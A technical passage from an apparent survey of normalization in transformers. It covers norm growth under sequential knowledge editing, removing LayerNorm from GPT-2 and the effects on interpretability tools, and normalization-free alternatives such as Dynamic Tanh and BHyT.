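The figures are average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. An adapter with 0.04% of the model's parameters came within a point of full fine-tuning in all three models. But the comparison with ReFT is weak evidence about the site, because ReFT also edits the residual stream and the researchers applied it at every layer. The form of the adapter must account for much of the gap. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effect of the site from the effect of steering at every layer.

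Steering after the block also can't replace every weight change. A linear adapter there transforms the sum of the MLP's output and the skip path's contents, while a change to the output matrix affects only the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues prove that each method can produce changes that the other can't if the MLP's internal activations stay fixed.

### Repeated factual edits

Weight edits can also replace single facts, for instance by making a model name Singapore as the capital of Malaysia. Methods known as locate-then-edit treat an MLP's output matrix as a memory. The internal activations at the last token of "Malaysia" act as a key $k$, and the matrix returns the value $Wk$. The method searches for a new value $v^*$ that makes the model give the desired answer, then changes the matrix to return it. The simplest update is

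$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^\top}{\|k\|^2}.$$

This turns an activation edit at one token into a weight edit. The weight edit reproduces the activation edit exactly for the key $k$, but it also changes the output for every other key that is not orthogonal to $k$.

Repeating such edits tends to enlarge the matrix. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show that one update changes its squared norm, the sum of its squared entries, by

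$$\|W'\|^2-\|W\|^2=\frac{\|v^*\|^2-\|Wk\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. As the norm grows, the search finds longer new values, which increase the norm further. If each edit added 5% to the squared norm, 100 edits would multiply the norm by more than 11. In Llama 3 and GPT-J, the measured growth was close to exponential, and editing success fell as the norm rose.

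In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) measured how 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B affected the residual stream. The edits changed the MLP output matrices of layers 4 to 8. The norms of these matrices grew more than tenfold with a method called MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit, which restricts each update to protect existing knowledge. Layer 8's share of the summed lengths of all sublayer outputs rose from 1% to 7% with AlphaEdit and to almost 40% with MEMIT. The combined share of the five edited layers reached 85% with MEMIT.

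A pre-norm model doesn't limit the size of such a write. Suppose the final residual stream is the sum of 64 perpendicular updates of length 1, so its length is 8. If five of them grow to length 10, the stream's length rises to 23.6, and the final norm shrinks every other contribution to about a third of its former size. Later sublayers can't easily offset this, because their outputs don't grow with the stream.

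Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and argue that it is how the edits succeed. But when they penalized changes to the matrix, MEMIT's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 50% to 86%, so edits can succeed without such extreme growth. Because the penalty limits every change to the matrix, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. Liu and colleagues came closer by keeping the direction of each new value and resetting only its length to one typical of the unedited model. Average editing success rose from 51.9% to 89.3%, which is good evidence that length itself causes much of the damage.

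In a companion study from the same Berkeley group, *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL. The norm of the edited matrix grew, but the residual stream at layer 40 shrank to roughly half its original length, probably because later layers added less to the stream once their input was unlike what they received in training. The edited layer's share of the stream would then rise both because its own output grew and because the rest of the stream shrank.

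The same study found that ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 also enlarged the weight matrices, but without comparable harm. The researchers suggest that growth does little damage when all the matrices grow together. The pre-norm design supports this explanation, because the final norm's output doesn't depend on the length of the residual stream vector.

### Would an output norm cap the growth?

The formula implies that an output norm would stop an edited layer from dominating the stream, because no update could be longer than $\sqrt d$ times the largest gain. In the example with 64 updates, the five edited layers would keep their original share.

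The output norm caps the length of a layer's output but not its direction. Suppose repeated edits add an unwanted vector of length 10 to a raw output of length 1, at right angles to it. With a gain of 1, the output norm would shrink the original part to a tenth of its usual size. The other layers would keep their influence, but the edited layer would lose most of its original contribution.

None of these growth studies included an output-norm model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) edited one, Gemma 2 2B, but didn't report the norm of its matrices or the length of its updates. The study made 2,000 edits to each model. The CounterFact columns show how often the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the ZsRE columns show accuracy on a question-answering test.

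| Model | CounterFact before | CounterFact after | ZsRE before | ZsRE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 32.7% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.7% | 99.8% | 40.9% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.8% | 45.3% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.4% | 48.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Suresh and Hariharan attribute AlphaEdit's failure on Gemma 2 to the norm after the MLP, because the method assumes that a change to the matrix adds linearly to the stream. That assumption is certainly false for Gemma 2, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the failure. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, which has no output norm, and Phi-3's scores before editing suggest a fault in the test set-up. The unedited Gemma 2 also scored unusually low on ZsRE, even after the researchers corrected an error in how they handled its tokens.

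In Gemma 2, the edits moved the CounterFact score from about 13% to near the 50% expected from guessing, and the score for leaving related facts intact fell from 86% to 55%. The edits evidently damaged the model rather than having no effect, and an output norm's cap on length would not prevent such damage.

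## Can normalization be removed from a trained model, and does that make it easier to interpret?

Freezing the scale makes normalization linear for one analysis, but the model still recomputes the scale and divides by it every time it runs. Some researchers have instead retrained GPT-2 models until they work without the division. Each normalization layer in such a model is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so it can be folded entirely into the neighbouring weights.

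### Replacing the scale with a constant

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, started with GPT-2 small, a pre-norm model with 12 layers and 25 LayerNorms. He replaced the standard deviation $\sigma$, which the model computes for each token, with a constant $\bar\sigma$:

$$\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta .$$

The constant is the average standard deviation over 16 text prompts. If the average is 10, the sublayer receives a vector 20% longer than before for a token whose own standard deviation is 12. The method relies on most tokens having similar standard deviations. The first token of a text and the end-of-text marker have much larger ones, so Heimersheim gave them a second constant and later removed it.

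Replacing a token's normalization scale with an average changes the model's output even without an edit, whereas freezing the scale at the token's own recorded value does not. When Heimersheim switched all the LayerNorms to averages at once, the loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and fine-tuning could not repair the model.

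He therefore removed the layers gradually and kept training the model in between. The schedule that gave the best model was:

| Training step | Change |
|---|---|
| 0–200 | None; all LayerNorms stay active |
| 200–420 | Remove the norms before the MLPs, one layer every 20 steps |
| 440–660 | Remove the norms for the queries and keys, one layer every 20 steps |
| 680–1,010 | Remove the norms for the values, one layer every 30 steps |
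| 1,040 | Remove the final norm |
| 1,060 | Withdraw the special constant for the end-of-text marker |
| 1,160 | Withdraw the special constant for the first token |
| 1,200 | Stop |

In GPT-2, each attention sublayer computes its queries, keys and values from the output of one LayerNorm. Heimersheim gave the values a separate LayerNorm because they were more sensitive to its removal than the queries and keys were. This is likely because the scale of the queries and keys affects only where a head attends, whereas the scale of the values multiplies what the head writes to the residual stream.

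Each step used about 490,000 tokens, and a run took about two hours on one GPU. Heimersheim compared the result with a control, the same model fine-tuned on the same kind of text with its LayerNorms intact. On OpenWebText, the training data, the loss was 3.000 without LayerNorm and 2.966 in the control. On The Pile, it was 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 in the control. He estimates that shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million would also raise the loss by 0.05. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, was 29.5% without LayerNorm and 30.0% in the control. Guessing gives 25%, so this test could hardly have revealed much damage.

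The control matters because the original GPT-2 small scored 3.095 on OpenWebText, and comparing against that score would have made removal look like an improvement.

### Extending the method to GPT-2 XL

Baroni, Khara and colleagues, in *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest being GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They removed the norms in the same order as Heimersheim, but the larger models were less stable. The loss sometimes jumped so high that a run could not recover, most often while they were removing the norms for the values.

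They made two changes to prevent this. They updated each average during training instead of computing it once in advance, so that the constant matched the model's current activations when they switched to it. They also added a term to the training loss that penalized differences between the first token's standard deviation and those of the other tokens at the final norm. The closer these standard deviations are, the less error comes from using one constant for all tokens.

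The released XL model took 800 steps and 26 GPU-hours, compared with 14 GPU-hours for its control. On The Pile, filtered to remove sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the gap to the control was 0.065 for Small, 0.063 for Medium, 0.009 for Large and 0.017 for XL. Baroni and colleagues report gaps of 0.03 to 0.1 because they compare each model with the best baseline, which must be the original GPT-2, since the gaps to the control are smaller. More fine-tuning didn't close the gap, and they conclude that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit.

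On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of the 10,000 test sequences caused this. In each, the loss first rose above 50 at a form feed, tab or line break that was part of a combination absent from the fine-tuning text. It then climbed to as much as 5 million over the following tokens. Elsewhere the model behaved normally, and its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original.

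A loss of 5 million means that some wrong token's logit exceeded the right token's logit by about 5 million. This can't happen with a final norm, which limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding. If a constant replaces the norm, an unusually long residual stream vector produces correspondingly large logits. Later tokens can also attend to the affected position, which would explain why the loss stayed high. Average loss on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how such a model behaves on unusual input, which an intervention can easily create.

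### Removing every norm at once

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, avoid the long schedule by blending the two versions of each layer. For RMSNorm, the blend is

$$g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\rho}+(1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot x ,$$

where $\rho$ is the token's root mean square, $c$ is a constant and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second gain that starts as a copy of $\gamma$. All the layers share the gate $g$, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. The researchers choose $c$ so that the two versions agree as closely as possible when the gate begins to fall. At $g=0$, only a fixed multiplication is left.

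They tested the LayerNorm version of this method on GPT-2, once with the final norm kept and once with every norm removed. The table gives the loss on the filtered Pile:

| GPT-2 model | Control | Baroni and colleagues, all removed | Kanavalau and colleagues, final norm kept | Kanavalau and colleagues, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.837 | 2.842 |
| Medium | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.594 | 2.619 |
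| Large | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.491 | 2.481 |
| XL | 2.382 | 2.399 | 2.384 | 2.400 |

The gradual blend did better than the staged removal in the three smaller models and about equally well in XL. In Large, it also did better than the control. The lasting gap Baroni and colleagues found may therefore come partly from their procedure rather than from the missing division. The XL model also didn't show the extreme losses, with losses on the unfiltered Pile of 2.53 with the final norm and 2.65 without it.

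The final norm was the hardest to remove, and Kanavalau and colleagues prove why. Suppose the right token has a logit of 2 and its only rival has a logit of 0, which gives a loss of 0.127. Doubling both logits lowers the loss to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. With a final norm, lengthening the residual stream can't lower the loss this way, because the norm discards the stream's length. Without one, each training step on a token that the model already predicts correctly makes the stream longer. In small models that the researchers trained from scratch, the logits grew rapidly after they removed the final norm.

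To fix this, they add a penalty of $\lambda(s-s_{\text{target}})^2$, where $s$ is the scale of the final residual stream and $s_{\text{target}}$ is its average before removal began. Baroni and colleagues' penalty makes the scale similar across tokens but doesn't hold it to a particular value.

### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

Researchers remove normalization mainly to get simpler answers about what each component does. Baroni and colleagues tested this on direct logit attribution, which uses a frozen scale to credit each component with a share of a logit. They compared it with the effect of subtracting the component's output from the final residual stream and letting the final norm recompute its scale. Their direct effect therefore includes the change in scale, which Rushing and Nanda leave out.

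The attribution and the direct effect differ because removing a component also changes the normalization scale, as in ablation. In the earlier example, a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15, but removing it lowered the logit by only 0.21 because the scale changed by 2%. The attribution was therefore more than twice the direct effect.

The researchers measured the error for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. They took the logit of the correct next token and divided the average absolute error by the average size of the direct effect:

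| Version of GPT-2 small | Error of direct logit attribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned control | 58% | 39–75% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero follows from linearity. If a matrix $A$ and a constant $b$ turn the finished stream $r$ into logits, then removing a component $c$ changes them by

$$(Ar+b)-\big(A(r-c)+b\big)=Ac ,$$

which is also the component's attribution. The measurement confirms that the removal worked, but no other result was possible. The 49% is the informative number. It shows that in an ordinary pre-norm model the final scale matters a great deal to the effect of removing a single head.

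The 49% is an error only when we use frozen-scale attributions to predict what removing a head would do while the scale is free to change. The percentage would change if the score were the difference between two logits.

### Attribution patching does not improve

Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, is exact if the rest of the model is linear. Normalization had been a leading suspected cause of its errors, because the gradient through LayerNorm is zero along the residual stream's own direction.

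Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate. They used 480 prompts like one in which John hands Mary a drink and the model has to supply the right name. They paired prompts that differed in the order of the names and patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control, so a positive difference would mean that removal helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement.

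Other nonlinear steps must therefore be enough to make the estimate inaccurate. These include the MLP's activation function and several steps in attention, which multiplies queries by keys, passes the products through a softmax and multiplies the result by the values. Patching the whole stream at a position is also a large change, and a gradient approximates the effect of large changes poorly when the function is curved.

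Despite this result, LayerNorm may have caused some of the error in the original model. Removing it can make the remaining nonlinear steps harder to approximate. With LayerNorm, doubling the length of every token's stream leaves the attention scores unchanged. Without it, the queries and keys both double, so the scores become four times as large, apart from the effect of the biases. The softmax then receives changes in scale that normalization used to remove. This could have added enough error to offset the reduction from removing LayerNorm's division, and the experiment measured only the total error.

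### What else changed in the models

In GPT-2 medium, the first token's activation vector is normally far longer than those of other tokens. An attention head in layer 3 increases its length from about 500 to 3,600. In the model without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, much like that of other tokens. This change is almost unavoidable when every vector is scaled by the same constant, because a vector seven times longer would enter the next sublayer seven times larger. The penalty on uneven scales also encouraged the change, but Baroni and colleagues saw it without the penalty too.

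Many heads attend mostly to the first token when there is no useful information for them to retrieve, a pattern known as an attention sink. After normalization was removed, the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Most sinks remained even though the first token's vector no longer had its unusual length, so that length can't be essential to them.

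Confidence neurons, which work through the final scale, had no effect once LayerNorm was removed. In GPT-2 medium, the same three neurons stood out before and after removal, with large output weights that hardly favour any token. In the original model, setting all three to their average activations lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. Doing the same in the model without LayerNorm changed neither. The effect was already weaker in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning caused part of the decline.

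The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The 2025 version of the paper gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, but with an interval from 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.019. That would mean the error nearly doubled.

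When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three confidence neurons in the control version of GPT-2 small, its entropy dropped to that of the model without LayerNorm. The losses still differed by about 0.06, which is nearly the whole gap between the two models. So the missing neurons could explain why the model without LayerNorm is more confident, but not why its predictions are worse. The pressure towards larger logits that Kanavalau and colleagues describe is another possible explanation.

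Overconfidence was also much weaker in the largest model, GPT-2 XL. Its entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the fine-tuned control and 2.381 without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm therefore left the model slightly less confident than fine-tuning alone did, although its calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.025.

### How edits behave without the division

With a constant scale, adding a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream changes a sublayer's input by

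$$\frac{1}{\bar\sigma}\,\gamma\odot(\delta-\bar\delta),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates. This holds exactly for an edit of any size, and the change is the same for every token. The earlier example added 50 on the third axis of (3, 4, 0, 0). RMSNorm turned that into 1.99 and shrank the other coordinates to a tenth of their values. With a fixed scale of 2.5, the edit arrives as 20 and the others stay at 1.2 and 1.6.

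Without normalization, small interventions are easier to understand. A steering coefficient means the same thing whether a token's activation is long or short. Removing a head no longer rescales everything else, so any self-repair that remains must come from later sublayers.

Removing LayerNorm makes strong edits more dangerous. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the harm from steering levels off as steering gets stronger, but this depends on normalization, so the harm has no such limit in a model without LayerNorm. Even with no edits to its activations, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a loss in the millions on three sequences.

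### Do the findings carry over to the original model?

Heimersheim writes that nobody knows whether an insight from the model without normalization would transfer to the original, but he thinks it might, since other interpretability tools have transferred between related models. His main aim doesn't depend on this transfer, because researchers study GPT-2 small as a convenient example of a language model, and an equally capable model with a simpler structure could serve the same purpose.

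That is a good reason to study the altered models, but findings about them may not hold for the original. A researcher who looked only at the model without LayerNorm would conclude that confidence neurons do nothing and that first tokens are like any others, and both conclusions would be false of GPT-2 as OpenAI released it.

Some evidence suggests that much of the mechanism for the name task survived the removal of normalization. Fine-tuning used a small fraction of the original training data, the same confidence neurons were still recognizable by their weights, and attribution patching gave very similar results across the layers of all three versions of GPT-2 small. A circuit found in the simplified model is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about the original, but it still has to be tested by ablation or patching in the original, with normalization active.

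Heimersheim also argues that the common practice of freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour, because a model can adapt to constant scales. But a model that can be retrained to work without the division may still have used it before retraining. GPT-2's confidence neurons did use it, and freezing the scale hides most of their effect.

Baroni and colleagues' claims became more cautious for a similar reason. The July 2025 version, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* says only that these models can perform comparably without it at inference, which fits the experiments better.

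### Newer models and other placements

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its largest version is small by present standards. In slides from April 2026, Baroni and colleagues still list as an open question whether removing normalization works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Heimersheim named two interpretability projects that were using his model in 2024, both then unfinished. Kanavalau and colleagues used the later models as a baseline for their method.

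*DaMN* (Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues, 2026) deletes normalization layers from image models such as ViT-B and Swin-B to save time and energy. *Pangu Light* used fixed output scales for the same reason. It is the closest precedent for removing normalization from a sandwich model, but it left the input norms and the final norm in place.

Full removal is algebraically possible in a sandwich model. If the scales are held constant, the input and output norms all fold into neighbouring matrices, leaving a plain sum of sublayer outputs, as in the altered GPT-2. It is less clear whether fine-tuning could bring the loss back down, because the lengths of the raw outputs may vary more between tokens than the standard deviations in GPT-2 do.

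Post-norm would change more. Its norms sit on the skip path, so each constant rescales the stream itself. With RMSNorm, one update becomes

$$x_{k+1}=D_k\big(x_k+F_k(x_k)\big),$$

where $D_k$ is a fixed diagonal matrix that holds the gain divided by the constant scale. Let $P_k$ be the product of all the earlier matrices, and measure the stream as $y_k=P_k^{-1}x_k$. If no gain is zero, then

$$y_{k+1}=y_k+P_k^{-1}F_k(P_ky_k).$$

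The skip path now contains only additions, so a post-norm model with constant scales is equivalent to a plain residual model. A vector added to $y_k$ would stay on the skip path unchanged to the end. For edits, the placements differ only because the scale depends on the token.

Results on GPT-2 may not predict how well a post-norm model would work after its normalization is removed. In *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, Singhal and Kim (2025) studied 13 vision and language models. They found that LayerNorm affects learning and memorization differently in pre-norm and post-norm models, and that the norms in early layers matter most.

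### Models trained without normalization

Another way to avoid the division is to train without it from the start. Before Heimersheim's work, the only language models available without LayerNorm were tiny, such as the four-layer TinyModel. Kanavalau and colleagues came close to this approach by lowering their gate during the initial training of models with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. Removing every norm raised the final loss by 0.8% to 1.8%, though they excluded a run that had gone wrong at one model size. Folding the constants into the weights let their largest model generate text up to 18% faster.

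Without normalization, other design choices may need to change. *ReLU's Revival* compared activation functions in language models without LayerNorm and found that ReLU gave 8.2% better perplexity than GELU, the usual choice in transformers. ReLU would also help with interpretability, because a ReLU MLP is exactly linear as long as the same neurons stay active.

Most recent work replaces normalization with another function instead of leaving a gap. Dynamic Tanh, from 2025, computes

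$$\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta ,$$

with a single learned number $\alpha$ per layer. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. As *SCALAR* (2025) recounts, the idea came from the observation that LayerNorm's outputs, plotted against its inputs, often trace such a curve. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for a better curve and arrived at Derf, which uses the error function $\operatorname{erf}(\alpha x+s)$. It outperformed LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) places both functions where pre-norm has its input norms, so the skip path stays untouched.

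These functions act on each coordinate separately, which removes the shared scale. For the earlier vector (3, 4, 0, 0), with $\alpha=0.5$ and no gain or bias, the first two outputs are 0.91 and 0.96. Adding 50 to the third coordinate raises its output from 0 to almost 1 and leaves the first two unchanged.

The path into the sublayer is still not linear, because each coordinate passes through tanh(0.5x). If two heads each add 1 to a coordinate that was 0, either one alone would give 0.46, but together they give 0.76 instead of 0.92. So the output can't be split into one contribution per head. The effect of a small edit also depends on the coordinate's current value. The edit gets through at half its size if that value is 0, but at only 9% if it is 3. An edit to several coordinates can therefore change direction, though it still doesn't affect the coordinates it left alone.

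Another drawback is that the model loses the rotational symmetry that SliceGPT depends on, so the individual coordinates of the residual stream take on a special role.

Some analyses need only a substitute for normalization that acts on each coordinate separately. *SCALAR* measures how features in small language models influence one another, which requires the Jacobian of a whole MLP block. LayerNorm's scale makes each output depend on every input, but Dynamic Tanh's Jacobian is diagonal, with entries $\gamma_i\alpha\,(1-\tanh^2(\alpha x_i))$, which made the calculation practical.

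Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, point out that in deep language models with Dynamic Tanh, the residual stream still grows with depth, as it does under pre-norm. Because $\alpha$ is the same for every token, a large enough residual vector pushes many coordinates onto the flat part of the curve, where different values give nearly the same output. Their replacement, BHyT, divides by the token's own root mean square before applying the tanh. This keeps the inputs in a useful range but brings back a scale that depends on all of the token's coordinates.

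| Layer | Does an edit change the other coordinates? | Can the output be split exactly into contributions? | Does the output stay within a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Yes | Only with a frozen scale | Yes |
| RMSNorm with a constant scale | No | Yes | No |
| Dynamic Tanh or Derf | No | No | Yes |
| BHyT | Yes, before attention | No | Yes |

BHyT measures the stream's scale only once per block, before attention. For the MLP, it reuses that measurement and adds an estimate of attention's contribution, which depends on the weights and the length of the text but not on the token. A vector added before attention therefore changes the scale for both sublayers, while the same vector added between attention and the MLP leaves the MLP's scale unchanged, as if a researcher had frozen it. Byun and colleagues designed this shortcut for speed, and their 1-billion-parameter model generated text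 1.8% faster with BHyT than with RMSNorm.
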